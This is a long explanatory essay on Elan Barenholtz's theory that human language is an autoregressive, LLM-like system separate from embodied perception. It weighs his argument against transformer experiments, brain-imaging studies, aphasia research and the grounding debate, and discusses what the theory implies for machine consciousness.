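# Elan Barenholtz on language and embodied cognition as two separate systems in the mind

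## Why Barenholtz thinks language runs on its own

Elan Barenholtz, a cognitive scientist at Florida Atlantic University, argues that human language is a self-continuing system of words that runs alongside the older processes that let people and other animals perceive, feel and act. In his account, a speaker generates each word from the words before it, much like a large language model (LLM), the kind of AI system behind chatbots. What a person sees or feels can start or redirect this process, but it then continues according to the relationships between words.

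Barenholtz came to the idea from studying vision. According to MPCR Laboratory's *Elan Barenholtz, Ph.D*, his profile page at a laboratory he co-founded, he took a doctorate at Rutgers University, began by researching how people see and recognise objects, and turned towards AI over the past decade. In Thoughtforms Life Podcast's *Discussion #1 with Elan Barenholtz*, a talk with the biologist Michael Levin, he called his earlier work broadly Bayesian, meaning that it treated perception as the mind inferring what is true of the outside world from uncertain evidence. LLMs changed his view because, he said, they generate language without modelling anything external. He concluded that "language just continues itself".

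### How a language model continues a text

An LLM reads and writes tokens, which are words or parts of words. It represents each token by an embedding, a long list of numbers that gives the token's position in a space with many dimensions. *LLMs show language does not describe reality*, a magazine essay Barenholtz published on 19 May 2026, uses the example of "red". The word's position reflects its relations to "orange", "blood", "firetruck", "angry" and "stop", but nothing at that position resembles the look of red.

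From the tokens so far, the model computes a probability for every possible next token. It picks one, adds it to the sequence, and starts again with the longer sequence. This procedure is autoregression. The probability of a whole sequence is the product of each token's probability given the tokens before it:

P(w₁, w₂, …, wₙ) = P(w₁) × P(w₂ | w₁) × … × P(wₙ | w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

The vertical bar means "given". Suppose, with invented numbers, that a model gives "dogs" a probability of 0.02 as the first word, "chase" 0.1 after "dogs", and "cats" 0.3 after "dogs chase". The sentence "dogs chase cats" then has a probability of 0.02 × 0.1 × 0.3 = 0.0006. For "cats chase dogs", suppose the probabilities are 0.02, 0.05 and 0.01, which multiply to 0.00001. The first sentence is sixty times as probable as the second, even though they contain the same words, because each word's probability depends on the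 words before it.

Using the formula doesn't commit anyone to a theory of language, because the probability of any sequence, from weather records to chess moves, factors in the same way. An LLM's achievement is estimating the factors well from long and varied contexts.

### From text to the human brain

Barenholtz's own term is autogeneration. A body of data is autogenerative if its statistical structure is enough to generate more data of the same kind. Autoregression is one way to exploit that property. In the talk with Levin, he allowed that there are others, such as diffusion models, which can fill in many tokens at once. He thinks people work autoregressively, but the success of LLMs does not by itself establish that.

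His argument runs as follows.

1. An LLM can learn from text alone, without eyes, ears or a body.
2. It nevertheless produces competent language on almost any subject.
3. So text must already contain the structure that continuing it requires.
4. People created language and use it every day, so the human brain probably exploits the same structure.

The May 2026 essay opens with a thought experiment. Archaeologists dig up clay tablets from a lost civilisation, with no bilingual text or living descendants to help them translate. Somebody finds an algorithm that derives the symbols on the right side of each tablet from those on the left. The discovery would be extraordinary, but people would still ask what the symbols mean. Barenholtz then replaces the tablets with the internet and the algorithm with an LLM. English words are as arbitrary to the model as the symbols on the tablets, yet it still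 produces English. He infers that producing language does not require grounding, which is the connection between a word's meaning and perceiving or acting on the thing it refers to.

As a claim about text, this is hard to dispute. Many current systems also learn from images and human ratings of their answers, but models trained on text alone were already fluent. However, people who had seen red things wrote the sentences a model learns from when it learns where "red" belongs, so grounding may have shaped the statistics even if a machine can use them without grounding.

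The inference from language models to humans needs a further premise, since two systems can produce the same output by different means. Barenholtz supplied one in replies to readers of his essay "You're an LLM". He argued that if people generated language by other machinery, such as syntax or grounding, the self-generating structure in text would be "unaccounted for" and extremely surprising. But a rival account can explain that structure, since people who describe a fairly stable world in a fairly regular grammar will produce predictable text whatever machinery they use. Barenholtz's best answer is that language is more than predictable. He thinks many orderly records cannot be continued from their own statistics the way language can.

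Barenholtz makes the comparison more literally on some occasions than on others. In those replies he wrote that human language "is also an LLM", living beside a feeling, animal intelligence. In the blurb for their interview, *The Theory That Shatters Language Itself*, Jaimungal attributes to him the view that brains mirror the structure of LLMs "exactly", but the wording is Jaimungal's. Barenholtz is more careful in the May 2026 essay. Bishop and Cowley (2026), in *How Do I Know What to Say Next?*, quote its statement that "it's not that the brain is literally an LLM". He proposes instead that the brain may exploit the same structure and generate words from previous words. He also told Levin that he does not suppose the brain divides language into tokens as the models do. These statements are consistent if "LLM" means a way of producing words rather than a type of network.

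### The Fibonacci experiments

Barenholtz compares transformers, the network design behind LLMs, to jello, which takes the shape of its mould. By this analogy, the models contributed little, and the discovery was that language has a structure they could take on. As support, he described to Levin some simple experiments with number sequences. His transformers did badly on both Fibonacci sequences, where each number is the sum of the previous two (1, 1, 2, 3, 5, 8), and Tribonacci sequences, where each is the sum of the previous three. He concluded that such data follow an external rule and so have no structure of their own for a transformer to take on. He gave no model sizes, training details or scores.

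Published results contradict the general claim. Chen, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Capability and Interpretability of Transformers on Multi-task Recurrence*, trained small transformers on sequences of this family with arithmetic modulo 127, which replaces each sum with its remainder after division by 127, so 100 and 50 are followed by 23. For two-term rules, they trained the models on 70 per cent of the possible starting pairs and tested them on sequences in which no pair of neighbouring numbers had appeared in training. A four-layer model learned the Fibonacci rule together with a second rule to over 98 per cent accuracy, although its input did not indicate which rule a sequence followed and some of the numbers were hidden. The model had to be trained in stages, because training on the whole task at once failed.

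The researchers also checked whether such models apply a rule or recall whole sequences. They replaced the early part of a sequence with random numbers and left only a short stretch at the end that followed the rule. Models that had learned two rules without hidden numbers still continued the recent pattern correctly at least 98 per cent of the time. An earlier paper, *(How) Can Transformers Predict Pseudo-Random Numbers?* (2025), reports that a model with one layer and one attention head could learn number generators with a fixed modulus.

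Chen and colleagues' models had more trouble with Tribonacci-like rules. Because each Tribonacci number is the sum of the previous three, it also equals twice the previous number minus the one four places back. This formula needs two inputs instead of three. When such a shortcut was available almost from the start of a sequence, the models readily learned it and struggled with the original rule. They succeeded with four-term rules when a two-term shortcut existed and mostly failed otherwise.

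Barenholtz may well have seen real failures. Ordinary Fibonacci numbers grow without limit, so a model trained on them soon has to process numbers it wasn't trained on, whereas arithmetic modulo 127 uses only 127 tokens. That could explain the difference, but his description is too brief to be sure.

Barenholtz could reply that the Fibonacci rule is itself statistical structure in the data, since any two neighbouring numbers determine the next with probability one. That is fair, but it removes his contrast between statistical structure and rules. If any learnable rule counts as structure in the data, we can't infer from a transformer's success with language what kind of structure it found, and it may have found grammatical rules.

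### Evidence from speech, reading and brain recordings

To extend his argument from text to people, Barenholtz relies on facts about how humans speak and read. People begin sentences without knowing how they will end, and they abandon constructions that fail. In his replies to readers, he adds that effort varies with predictability and cites two well-known kinds of error. In a garden path sentence such as "the horse raced past the barn fell", readers take "raced" as the main verb and have to start again at "fell". In agreement attraction, a speaker makes the verb agree with a nearby plural noun instead of the subject, as in "the key to the cabinets are". He notes that both effects grow with distance.

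A generator that updates on its context would behave in these ways, but so would a speaker who plans a message and then words it piece by piece, or a reader who builds grammatical analyses word by word and favours the likelier ones. Incremental processing rules out theories in which the mind waits for the end of the sentence, but few people hold such theories.

Brain recordings once seemed to offer more direct evidence. Researchers played stories to listeners and found that the embedding of a word could predict brain activity well before the listener heard that word. They took this as strong evidence that the brain anticipates upcoming words. *Language Models*, a commentary in the journal *eLife*, describes a 2026 reanalysis by Inés Schönmann and colleagues that explained the result without assuming that the brain predicts anything. Neighbouring words carry information about one another,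 so brain activity evoked by the current word will correlate with the next word anyway. The regularity in text that Barenholtz emphasises can therefore make a brain look predictive when it is not. He cannot count such recordings as support, although the dispute only partly concerns him, because he rejects the idea that the brain predicts external events and prefers to say that it generates its next useful output.

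In the same replies, he promised a paper compiling the evidence. He has two papers from 2026, but neither does this. In *World Properties without World Models* (Barenholtz, 2026), he shows that simple word associations contain much of the information about places, dates, pain and emotion that others had extracted from LLMs. This strengthens his case about text but adds no evidence about whether language runs on its own in people.

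*A scaling law of contextual persistence in human language* (Barenholtz, 2026) comes closer. For each document, Barenholtz gave two LLMs more and more of the text preceding a 30-token passage, up to 1,024 tokens, and recorded how far each model's perplexity fell. Perplexity is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each token. He then repeated the measurement with the preceding words scrambled and subtracted this second drop from the first. The difference, P(d), is the influence of word order at a distance of d tokens.

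Across ten written and spoken corpora, this influence fell as a power of distance, P(d) ∝ d^−α. The average α was 1.04, so influence was roughly proportional to 1/d, and a token 100 places back had about a tenth of the influence of a token 10 places back. But there are ten times as many tokens between 100 and 1,000 places back as between 10 and 100, so the two ranges contribute about equally. The effect nearly vanished on random sequences, and DNA and protein sequences did not follow a comparable law.

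Barenholtz finds it natural to read the curve as produced by an autoregressive process in people. He calls this "an interpretation, not a demonstrated mechanism", and grants that planning ahead, or retrieval from a structured memory of the conversation, might produce the same curve. He also grants that evidence from LLMs cannot settle the question, because they learned from human text and inherited its statistics. This is a large concession, because those inherited statistics also explain why LLMs sound like people, which was the main reason for thinking that people work like them.

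The paper proposes a test. Experimenters could scramble the text 10 to 20 or 100 to 110 tokens before a passage and measure how much readers slow down when they reach it. If Barenholtz is right, the slowdown should shrink with distance at the same near-1/d rate. A sharp drop at the limit of working memory would count against him.

### Who did what to whom

*Large language models poorly capture how word order shapes representations* (Fodor, Murawski and Suzuki, 2026), a brain-imaging study in *eLife*, tests the related claim that brains and transformers organise the meaning of a sentence alike. The study recruited 39 English speakers and analysed data from 30. Participants read 108 sentences, in most cases four times each, while a 7-tesla fMRI scanner tracked blood flow in their brains. Many sentences reused the same words in different roles, such as "The cameraman brought the equipment to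 the director" and "The director brought the cameraman to the equipment".

The researchers then asked which sentences the brain treats as similar. For every pair of sentences they compared the two patterns of brain activity, and they compared the same pairs within each computational model. A positive correlation between the two sets of similarities means that the model groups sentences roughly as the brain does. Over all 5,778 pairs, transformers did no better than a model that averages word embeddings and ignores order. The telling cases were the 918 pairs that shared much of their vocabulary. In the brain's language network these gave the following average correlations:

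| Model | Correlation with brain activity |
|---|---|
| Average of word embeddings, order ignored | −0.204 |
| Transformers (average of five) | −0.045 |
| Graph of the relations in the sentence | 0.047 |
| Separate embedding for each role (agent, patient and so on) | 0.070 |

The transformers rated role-swapped sentences as too similar. The positive correlations are small, and other people's ratings of the sentences' similarity also had almost no correlation with the brain data, which is a reason for caution about what the scans captured. Still, the gap between transformers and the role-based model was clear, and the researchers had predicted it before the experiment.

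This weakens one item on Barenholtz's list, the resemblance between LLM embeddings and brain activity, which was already in doubt. Dolan (2026), in *Human brains track who did what to whom*, reports that a well-known 2021 study found that transformers predicted nearly all the brain activity that could be predicted, but that a 2024 reanalysis attributed much of the match to how the researchers had split their data and to simple features of the recordings.

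Barenholtz could defend his wider theory in several ways. Most of the five transformers turn a finished sentence into one vector, while his theory concerns systems that write word by word. However, Llama 3, which does write word by word, also correlated negatively in nearly all its layers. A second reply is that the participants were reading, while his central claim is about producing words. A third is that LLMs plainly can use roles. When Fodor and colleagues asked GPT-4 to rate the similarity of the difficult pairs, its ratings correlated at 0.838 with human ratings, higher than those of any other method. The role-based model also relied on GPT-4 to label the roles.

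*Do Language Models Know Who Did What to Whom?* (Denning, Guo and colleagues, 2026) helps explain how both results can be true. In four language models, the overall representation of a sentence did not reflect who acted on whom, but some attention heads, the components that pass information between words, tracked it reliably. Barenholtz could also draw on *Unifying the structures of language in a neural population code* (Nastase, Zada and colleagues, 2026) to argue that LLMs can handle the expressiveness and context-sensitivity of ordinary language, which rule-based systems never could. A model that sorts words into roles cannot hold a conversation, even though it may match brain scans slightly better.

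The brain data therefore leave open the thesis that people generate words from previous words, but count against the stronger thesis that brains and transformers represent the result in the same form. Barenholtz's careful formulation does not need the stronger thesis, although the slogan "you're an LLM" suggests it.

### An archive or a living language

J. Mark Bishop and Stephen Cowley object to the word "language". They follow Roy Harris, an Oxford linguist who denied that words are labels with fixed meanings. For Harris, language is something people do together in a particular situation, with particular bodies and histories. Texts and recordings are what this activity leaves behind. Bishop and Cowley conclude that LLMs have revealed the structure of an archive of past speech and writing, not the structure of living language.

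They use Barenholtz's clay tablets to argue against him. The tablets, they say, are an archive whose self-predicting structure is real. But the meaning of the symbols belonged to the acts of the people who wrote them, and no algorithm run on the tablets can recover those acts. Klein (2025), in *What do Language Models Model?*, reaches a similar conclusion with a different argument. He holds that human language depends on mental formats richer than a linear one and that transformers support linear formats at best, so LLMs are models of the corpus they learn from, not of human capacities.

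Bishop and Cowley are otherwise sympathetic critics. They accept that speakers draw on the archive whenever they choose a word, and they think autogeneration explains why an utterance invites a continuation, which Harris left unclear. "There is a chair in the living room" might lead one listener to move the chair and another to ask why it matters. The range of possible responses comes from the archive, and which one follows depends on the situation.

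Barenholtz can build on that concession. If speakers exploit the archive's structure as they talk, then that structure also operates in living language, and an LLM that sustains a conversation nobody has had before is doing more than replaying a record. He can also point out that his 1/d law appeared in spontaneous English speech, which speakers can't go back and edit. But the law describes transcripts, which are still only traces of speech. Barenholtz acknowledges that he needs measurements on people to show that the structure drives a speaker.

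The critics' other complaint is about the body. In Harris's view, the body comes before language and helps to constitute every sign, whereas Bishop and Cowley say Barenholtz's account treats it as one participant in a loop of words, imagery, perception and movement. The two sides are closer on the order of evolution, since Barenholtz conjectures that brains were already continuing sequences of perception and action before there were words, and that language took over this machinery. They still disagree about whether the body helps choose the next word during speech or only supplies a prompt that language continues on its own.

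## How the linguistic and embodied systems exchange information

Barenholtz accepts that the body influences what a speaker says next, but he thinks it does so by prompting language from outside. He describes a linguistic system that handles words and their relations to one another, and an embodied system that perceives, feels and acts. In his replies to readers of "You're an LLM", he calls sensory and motor processes "inherently world-representational and non-symbolic". Jaimungal makes the same distinction in his summary of their interview, describing perception as analog and language as symbolic. An analog code varies continuously, as brightness does, whereas a symbolic code consists of separate items such as words. Because the codes differ, something has to translate what passes between the two systems.

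### From seeing to saying

In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast talk, Barenholtz gave the example of looking at Michael Levin and saying "Hey, there's Michael Levin". Language had to find out somehow that Levin was there, and he compared this to prompting a multimodal model, an AI model that takes in images as well as text. In a common design, one network turns a picture into lists of numbers, and a smaller network projects these into the space of the language model's word embeddings. The language model then treats them like extra tokens in its text. If people work in a similar way, the example has four steps:

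1. Barenholtz's visual system processes the light from Levin's face and recognises him.
2. A translation step turns the result into a position in linguistic space, near "Michael Levin" and the words that tend to accompany the name.
3. The linguistic system generates "Hey", then "there's", then "Michael", then "Levin".
4. It may carry on with "he works on frog embryos", which nothing in the scene supplies.

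If v stands for the translated percept, the probability of each word becomes P(wₙ | v, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁). Because v appears in the formula for every word, a prompt in this sense can affect the whole sentence, not only its start. If Levin walks out halfway through the sentence, a new v can change how it ends. The body therefore helps choose the next word, but Barenholtz claims it can do so only through translated input.

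### From words to images and actions

Words can also prompt the embodied system. In a 2025 talk, transcribed in Ludditus' hostile blog post *So-called neuroscientist*, Barenholtz describes remembering your mother's face as asking the "visual imagery system" for a picture of her. In his account, the system generates the picture on the spot and the brain doesn't store it anywhere, which is why people can picture her from the side, or making breakfast, as easily as from the front.

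Barenholtz's May 2026 essay uses the sentence "There is a chair in the living room" as an example. According to Bishop's comment beneath the essay, Barenholtz holds that the sentence's meaning lies in its capacity to generate fitting language, imagery and perceptual confirmation.

1. The words join the conversation so far, including the guest's complaint about her back.
2. Her linguistic system may continue in words, perhaps with "Is it a soft one?"
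3. The words also prompt her imagery system, which generates a chair in that room.
4. She now expects to see a chair when she goes in.
5. She walks there, sees it and sits down.

Bishop quotes the essay's closing line, "Language doesn't mean; it does". In Barenholtz's account, the word "chair" never needs to refer to the chair. The sentence succeeds if it leads the listener to a seat.

Barenholtz says almost nothing about how the translation works. He doesn't specify whether the embodied system passes on a whole scene or a short summary, how often it does so, or which parts of the brain do the converting. He also doesn't say what gets lost. Something must be, since most people can recognise a friend in a crowd but could not describe her face well enough for a stranger to pick her out. He hints at such a loss in his replies to readers, where he suggests that poetry may be an attempt by non-linguistic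 systems to convey more than the usual "message passing" allows.

Barenholtz also doesn't explain how people learn to translate between the two systems. Multimodal models usually learn to do this from pictures paired with text. Phillip Hart, another commenter on the essay, argues that children learn similarly, because they hear their carers use words for particular people and things and only later pick up patterns among the words. If so, the translation depends on the link between words and things that Barenholtz excludes from language.

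### Matching two codes without a dictionary

Barenholtz would have an answer if two systems could learn to translate between their codes without such pairs. In the same replies, he says several people had sent him an article about translating from one embedding system to another, which he calls "potentially strong support". He doesn't name the article, but his description fits *Harnessing the Universal Geometry of Embeddings* (Jha, Zhang and colleagues, 2025).

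Two text models usually turn the same sentence into very different lists of numbers, called embeddings, which can't be compared directly. Jha and colleagues trained a translator called vec2vec to convert between two models' embeddings without ever showing it the same text embedded by both. It converts each embedding into a shared intermediate space and then into the other model's space. During training, a second network learns to distinguish translated embeddings from real ones, and the translator learns to make them harder to distinguish. The researchers also penalised the translator if translating an embedding to the other space and back did not recover the original, or if translation changed how similar the embeddings were to one another.

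The researchers tested whether a translated embedding landed closer to the correct target than to any of the other 8,191 candidates. It did so in 82 to 100 per cent of cases when translating between text models. When they dropped the penalty for changing similarities, accuracy for one pair of models fell from 91 per cent to zero. The translator seems to work because the models arrange texts in much the same pattern, which is enough to align their embeddings.

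This result appeals to Barenholtz because it shows how systems might communicate when each has its own code and contains only relations among its own items. But the successful translation was between text models. The researchers also tried CLIP, a model trained on images together with captions. Accuracy ranged from 0 to 35 per cent when translating into CLIP's space and from 0 to 72 per cent when translating out of it, and the inputs were still texts. The researchers' hypothesis covers only networks trained on the same kind of data with the same objective.

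A broader version, the Platonic Representation Hypothesis, covers both vision and language. Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed it in 2024. It holds that as networks improve, their representations converge, even if some learn from images and others from text. *Back into Plato's Cave* (2026) found that richer captions bring image and text models closer together, but that the gain levels off before they agree as closely as models of the same kind do. It also found that recent models do not continue the trend of stronger language models matching vision models better. *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?* (2026) disputes this, finding that the trend continues if the captions are clean and informative, but it also reports a large remaining gap.

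In *Persistent Representational Misalignment Induces Vision-Language Model Failures*, Gideoni, Gelberg and colleagues (2026) report the most pessimistic result, which is that no linear transformation can align existing vision and language representations. They trace the mismatch to the data, so they don't expect larger models to remove it. Multimodal models are known for making mistakes on simple tasks, and those built from better-aligned parts made fewer of them.

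The mismatch fits Barenholtz's view, since it suggests that sight and language use different codes and that translating between them loses something. But it also makes it harder to explain how the translation arises. If the two patterns match only in part, people probably have to learn the connection by encountering words together with the things they refer to.

Some evidence suggests a closer match in people. In *Representations in vision and language converge in a shared, multidimensional space*, Simkova, Doerig and colleagues (2025) collected judgements of how similar scenes were, some based on photographs and some on captions, and found that the two sets of judgements had a similar structure. But people may silently describe a photograph while judging it, so language may have shaped both sets.

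### Perception and action as sequences

Barenholtz extends his theory beyond language by conjecturing that brains continued sequences before there were words. The mechanism that continues sentences could also learn how a hand moves or how a dropped object falls. He develops the conjecture in essays listed on his Substack, from "Beyond Prediction" (July 2025) to "The End of the World (Models)" (February 2026). The later essay's subtitle refers to "the illusion of the internal map", which is hard to reconcile with his earlier remark that sensory and motor processes represent the world.

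He contrasts the idea with predictive processing, the theory that the brain constantly predicts its sensory input and uses the errors to correct its model of the world. According to that theory, when someone catches a falling cup, the brain estimates where the cup is going, compares the estimate with what the eyes see, and adjusts. Barenholtz instead holds that the sights and movements so far lead directly to the next movement of the hand, much as the words so far lead to the next word. He says that prediction is for people who want to know about an external process, such as weather forecasters, whereas an animal has to find its way through the world.

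Barenholtz's account and predictive processing overlap considerably. Predictive theories also cover action, since a person can make a prediction come true by moving, and Barenholtz uses prediction to explain learning. In his replies he says that people naturally predict upcoming words and get feedback on whether their predictions were right. An LLM likewise learns from its prediction errors and then generates text without checking it against anything. He therefore disagrees with predictive processing about what the brain does once it has learned, and a test would have to look for error signals during ordinary, skilled behaviour.

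His own evidence is less specific. *LLMs and the Brain*, the abstract of his December 2025 keynote, lists priming without explicit memory, the stronger influence of recent events, the limits of short-term memory, and recollections that drift into invention. All of these show past activity affecting present behaviour, which most theories of memory also predict. In the abstract of a talk at the Wolfram Institute, he extends the principle to immune memory and the development of cells. He proposes that these are all non-Markovian, meaning that what happens next depends on a long history and not just on the latest state. Because the principle covers so much, it is hard to test in any one case.

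If perception, action and language all continue sequences, the linguistic and embodied systems work the same way but are separate in what they continue and the code they use. Two networks of the same design would differ similarly if one had learned from music and the other from chess games. According to the theory, either system should then be able to function, at least in part, without the other.

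### Colour words without colour

People born blind offer a partial test because they learn colour words without seeing colours. *Consensus Paper*, a review of research on abstract concepts, reports that many of them know that red is closer to orange than to green and that colours form a circle. They can also make causal inferences about colour. They must have learned this through communication, as colour can't be touched, smelt or tasted. *Is Red Heavier Than Yellow Even for Blind?* (Barilari, de Heering and colleagues, 2018) found that people blind from early life also share the impression that red is heavier than yellow, though less strongly than sighted people.

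Barenholtz would expect this if the relations among colours are present in language. But blind people's knowledge has gaps. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes an experiment by Connolly and colleagues in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruits and vegetables but did not use colour to sort them into groups. In another experiment, by Kim and colleagues, blind and sighted people agreed that elephants are larger than cows, but only the sighted judged bears to be larger than cows. *Adjectives improve color perception in visually impaired people through multisensory stimulation* adds that blind and sighted people agree more about the colours of bananas and stop signs than about those of artefacts whose colour has no function.

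So language conveys much of the structure of colour, and more where people have a reason to talk about colour. But the test can't show that language works without an embodied system, because blind people hear, touch and move. They may understand "red" partly through its links to warmth, ripeness or danger, which they know in other ways. They may also reason from what others tell them, which takes more than learning the statistical patterns of speech.

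Perception can also work without language. Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2024) found in *Object color knowledge representation occurs in the macaque brain* that macaques' brains represent the colours of familiar objects, although macaques have no developed language system.

### Reasoning without language

A stronger test is whether adults can think abstractly after losing most of their language. Hope Kean, Evelina Fedorenko and colleagues at MIT worked with two people who had severe aphasia after a stroke, which made it very difficult for them to understand and produce language. The researchers gave them two kinds of puzzles designed to involve no language (Michalowski, 2026, *Separating logic and language*). In one, the participants saw two lists of numbers and had to work out the rule that turned one into the other, such as reversing the digits or removing every number above a certain value,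 and then apply it to new lists. In the other, they chose the pattern that completed a grid of geometric shapes.

The two patients did as well as a control group, even as the puzzles became harder. They could also use gestures or a sketch to explain the rules they had found.

The researchers also scanned healthy adults while they reasoned, and the brain's language areas were not involved. Inductive reasoning, which draws a general rule from examples, engaged the multiple demand network, regions active in many kinds of difficult task. The McGovern Institute reports that deductive reasoning, in which participants judged whether a conclusion followed from its premises, surprisingly did not engage this network. According to *Evidence from Formal Logical Reasoning*, the preprint of the study, deduction used regions distinct from both this network and the language system.

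There were only two patients, but one is enough to show that a person can solve such puzzles with severely damaged language. Language may still have helped build the ability, since both patients spoke normally before their strokes. The puzzles Michalowski describes were also inductive, so the case for deduction depends more on the scans.

The study supports Barenholtz's claim that language is a system of its own, but it casts doubt on his statement to Levin that "language itself is intelligent". According to Scientific American, Fedorenko thinks language lets people share thoughts that other parts of the brain produce. If so, text contains the results of human reasoning but not the process, and an LLM trained on it might learn to reproduce those results through a different process. Barenholtz could still make the weaker claim that language is one kind of intelligence among several. LLMs solve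 problems by writing text, and the aphasia study doesn't show that people never reason in words.

The study also suggests that two systems are too few. Working out that a rule reverses the digits of a number is abstract reasoning, which is not language and not obviously perception, feeling or movement. Barenholtz would have to broaden the embodied system to include it or add a third system.

### When words change what people see

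Some experiments suggest that language and perception do more than exchange messages. Such an exchange might be enough for a heard word to direct a person's attention or call up an image. Winawer and colleagues (2007) compared Russian and English speakers in *Russian blues reveal effects of language on color discrimination*. Russian has no single word for blue and requires speakers to distinguish lighter "goluboy" from darker "siniy". Participants saw three blue squares and picked which of the lower two matched the one above. Russian speakers were faster when the two candidates fell on different sides of the goluboy/siniy boundary, and English speakers showed no such advantage. The Russian advantage disappeared when participants had to rehearse a string of digits silently, but not when they had to remember a spatial pattern.

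In *Language can boost otherwise unseen objects into visual awareness* (2013), Lupyan and Ward showed a picture to one eye and suppressed it with flashing patterns in the other. People were better at detecting the picture if they had just heard its name. Words can also affect how people learn categories. In *Language Is Not Just for Talking* (2007), Lupyan, Rakison and McClelland taught people to tell apart two kinds of imaginary aliens. Those who also learned a nonsense name for each kind learned to tell them apart faster, although the names gave them no extra information about which alien was which.

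*Memory and Representation of Vision-Related Verbs in Early Blind Individuals* summarises related studies in which words for actions activated the motor cortex and made matching movements easier, and words for colour or motion activated visual areas. It also notes the concern that much of this evidence is correlational, so the brain activity may result from understanding a word rather than contribute to it.

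Barenholtz can explain many of these effects as prompting. The Russian result even supports his view, because the perceptual bias disappeared when the digits occupied the language system, as one would expect if the bias came from a separate system. The alien experiment is harder to explain this way, since the names changed how people learned to sort what they saw. If words influence a child's categories from the start, language will already have shaped the embodied system that later prompts it.

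The boundary between the linguistic and embodied systems in the brain can shift. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* notes that in people born blind, the occipital lobe, which mainly processes vision in sighted people, responds to language. The two systems may be separable in adults even if they did not develop independently.

### Does understanding need grounding?

Stevan Harnad, a cognitive scientist, gave the classic objection to any account of meaning built from symbols alone. In *The Symbol Grounding Problem* (1990), he imagines someone trying to learn Chinese as a first language from a Chinese-Chinese dictionary. Each definition leads only to more Chinese words, so the learner never finds out what any of them refer to. Harnad concludes that at least some words must get their meaning from the learner's ability to identify the things they name by sensing and acting on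 them. Other words can then get their meaning from descriptions. Someone who knows "horse" and "stripes" from experience can understand "zebra" from the definition "a horse with stripes".

On this view, an LLM has the dictionary but not the learner's experience, and its sentences mean something because people can connect them to the world. The blind participants' knowledge of colour doesn't refute Harnad, since they could have built it from descriptions whose non-colour words they had grounded through touch, hearing and smell.

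Barenholtz rejects the demand. He told Levin that language doesn't refer in the way philosophers have supposed, and that if it runs on its own statistics, reference can't be what generates it. He said language still coordinates what people do, "probably" by a more indirect route, but admitted that he didn't yet understand how. Gary Lupyan, who studies how language affects thought, challenges Harnad's side with a different argument in the Brain Inspired episode *BI 164 Gary Lupyan*. He asks how much grounding words need if they mean nothing without it, and why adding a little should suddenly make meaning appear everywhere.

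Barenholtz has the stronger argument about producing sentences, but his answer is weaker for understanding them. The guest with the sore back finds a seat because the word "chair" reliably leads her to expect, recognise and use chairs. This is very close to the sensorimotor connection Harnad asks for, though Barenholtz places it in the translation between systems and Harnad makes it part of what the word means. If the living room has no chair, the sentence fails for that reason, whatever the surrounding words make probable. Barenholtz allows for this by including perceptual confirmation in the sentence's meaning, but this brings back much of what people ordinarily mean by reference.

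## What the separation implies for consciousness and the self

Qualia are the felt qualities of experience, such as how red looks or how a burn hurts. Barenholtz places them in the embodied system, which he calls the feeling "animal" intelligence. In his account, the linguistic system receives only a translated report of them. When a reader of "You're an LLM" objected that babies and animals feel pain, he replied that he had addressed the essay to the linguistic system inside each person.

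### From a burn to "it hurts"

Suppose someone touches a hot pan. Applied to this case, Barenholtz's account divides the work as follows.

1. Nerve endings in the skin respond to the heat, and a reflex through the spinal cord pulls the hand back.
2. The person feels a burning pain and a strong urge to protect the hand. All of this belongs to the embodied system, and a dog or a baby could go through it too.
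3. A translation step turns some features of the pain, such as its place and strength, into a prompt for the linguistic system.
4. The linguistic system generates "it hurts". At the doctor's, the same prompt might lead to "about six out of ten", and in front of a nervous child to "I'm fine".
5. The words can prompt the embodied system in turn. "Run it under the tap" sends the person to the sink.

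When a person in pain says "it hurts," the sentence can be accurate even though the part of the mind that produces it does not feel the pain.

### When a machine says it hurts

An LLM can carry out the fourth step alone. It can produce "It hurts" as a likely continuation of a story about a hot pan, without a burn or a translated sensation. If Barenholtz is right, a chatbot's fluent description of pain gives no reason to think that the chatbot is in pain.

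In his May 2026 essay, Barenholtz calls an LLM "blind, deaf, and unembodied" and writes that it knows nothing about the redness of "red". This denies the model any experience of colour without saying outright that LLMs are not conscious. In the Thoughtforms Life Podcast talk, he recalled deciding that image generators had "real intelligence", though of a non-human kind. His theory therefore allows for intelligent machines and leaves open whether they feel.

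Jonathan Birch, a philosopher who works on animal sentience, argued in January 2026 that the behaviour of LLMs is poor evidence of whether they are conscious. The models learned from a vast amount of human writing about feelings, so they can describe pain convincingly whether or not they feel any. Their denials are hardly better evidence, because developers can train a model to say that it has no feelings. In *Unconscious by default?* (2026), the neuroscientist Steve Fleming calls it equally dubious to say that AI is of course not conscious and to say that it probably already is.

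Barenholtz's account explains half of Birch's point by describing a process that produces the words without the feeling. It also makes the other half harder to dismiss, because if words and feelings are separate, as Barenholtz thinks, a machine could have feelings that its sentences don't express.

Animals and babies provide better evidence. A dog that limps and guards its paw did not learn this behavior from human writing. Such cases support Barenholtz's view that feeling doesn't need words, but almost everyone who believes that animals feel pain already accepts this. The cases can't show that feeling remains independent of language in an adult who has both. For example, someone waiting to give a speech may feel less afraid after deciding to call her racing heart excitement. Barenholtz can describe this as words prompting the embodied system, but her resulting feeling still depends partly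 on a word.

### Why people can talk about qualia

If the linguistic system has no access to qualia, it is odd that people discuss them so readily. Patients compare today's pain with yesterday's, and doctors rely on these reports. People learn the vocabulary from others, as an LLM does, but that can't fully explain when they use it. They say "it hurts" after touching hot pans and not cold ones, and less often after taking a painkiller. Whether they say it depends on the state of the embodied system, so Barenholtz can deny only that language has direct access to feeling.

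Indirect access could still allow fairly accurate reports of experience. A translated report can include where a pain is, how strong it is and whether it throbs, but it can't give someone who has never had a burn the feeling of one. People often complain that words fail them in this way, and the two-system picture offers a simple explanation, that something is lost in translation from one system's code to the other's. The philosopher Daniel Dennett thought instead that if qualia are supposed to escape every attempt at description, we should doubt that they exist.

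The harder problem is that people also claim their descriptions leave something out. It isn't clear how the linguistic system could detect this. If the report contains only places, strengths and comparisons, nothing in it indicates that anything is missing. Most speakers may have picked up the idea from others, but that doesn't explain how the first people to express it arrived at it.

Barenholtz could answer that the linguistic system learns about the gap when its descriptions fail. Someone asked to describe a pain tries "sharp", then "stinging", and rejects both. The embodied system only has to signal that a word doesn't fit, and after enough failures the person says that the pain is indescribable. This answer is plausible, but it also suits Dennett, because it explains why people would insist on indescribable feelings without appealing to the feelings themselves. The signal would have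 the same effect whether or not it felt like anything.

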